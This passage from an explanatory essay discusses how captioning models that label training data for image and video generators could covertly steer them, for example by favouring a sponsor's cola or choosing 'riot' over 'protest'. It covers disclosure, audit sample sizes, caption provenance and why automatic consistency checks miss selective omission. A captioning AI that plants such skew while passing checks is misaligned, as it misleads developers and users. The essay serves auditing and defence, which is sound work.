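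These figures are invented, and real generators would follow them less exactly. The published instructions for *Motif-Video 2B* and *LLaDA-Image* concern accuracy, format and neutral description, so they show no sign of such manipulation. Checking whether captions are true would not be enough to detect it, because every cola caption in the examples is correct and a checker could accept every use of "protest" and "riot".

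### Disclosure and audits

Useful disclosure would include the captioner's name and version, its full instructions, any sample captions, the share of human-written text and the tags used to filter out footage. In the cola example, the instructions alone might reveal the rule. But a captioner can produce the same pattern without being instructed to, so outsiders would also need a random sample of clips with their captions.

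To audit a captioner, people should first label what a sample of clips shows, without seeing the captions, and then count how often the captioner uses a given word for each group, such as men and women. Smaller differences require larger samples. With standard statistical settings, about 30 clips per group would usually be enough to detect the difference if the captioner used a word for 40% of men and 10% of women. Detecting a difference between 17% and 12% would take about 800 clips per group, and rare words or small groups could require many more.

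Records of where each caption came from make such counts easier to interpret. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a training set that stores several captions for each image, along with the source of each caption. An auditor who found a skew in the captions could check whether it came from the web text or from a particular captioning step. Developers could also train a small generator without the suspect captions to see whether its defaults change.

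Automatic consistency checks are likely to miss selective omission. Thoker and colleagues had a language model compare corrected captions with their drafts. For drafts from one of their two captioners, it judged 98.5% of the corrected captions consistent or compatible, and it classed 93% as compatible with omissions. Accepting omissions was reasonable because they wanted shorter, more accurate captions. An auditor looking for steering would have to check which details disappeared and for whom.

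### The case for plain description

Plain descriptions are easier to check than judgements. Two people watching a clip can usually agree that three children are pushing a fourth, but they may disagree about whether the scene is cruel or just rough play. If the captioner applies "cruel" inconsistently, an auditor has no agreed standard for counting its mistakes.

A plain label can also serve people with different aims. A school can block videos that contain a fight, while a film-maker can request one for a scene about bullying. If the captions build in one developer's judgement, both have to work around it. Rules in a rewriter or filter are also easier to change, because changing them doesn't require retraining the generator. Retraining may not fully fix the problem anyway, since in the experiment with moving letters, fine-tuning on correct captions often repaired only part of the damage done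 by faulty ones.

The main argument against plain description is that people do ask for "serene" rooms and "menacing" forests. A generator trained on captions without such words has to rely on its text encoder for their meaning. A captioner that describes images plainly is also not neutral, because it still has to choose what to mention. The cola captions, for example, contain no judgements but still reflect such choices.

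Developers who want mood words can put them in a separate field from the facts, like the atmosphere field in Chen and colleagues' format. A training program could then omit that field from a random share of captions, and an auditor could count its words separately. The most useful rule for the facts is to mention the same attributes for every group whenever they are visible. As in the earlier example of doctors, this makes the generator's defaults match the footage, so the sponsor's share of plain cola prompts would return to 30%.
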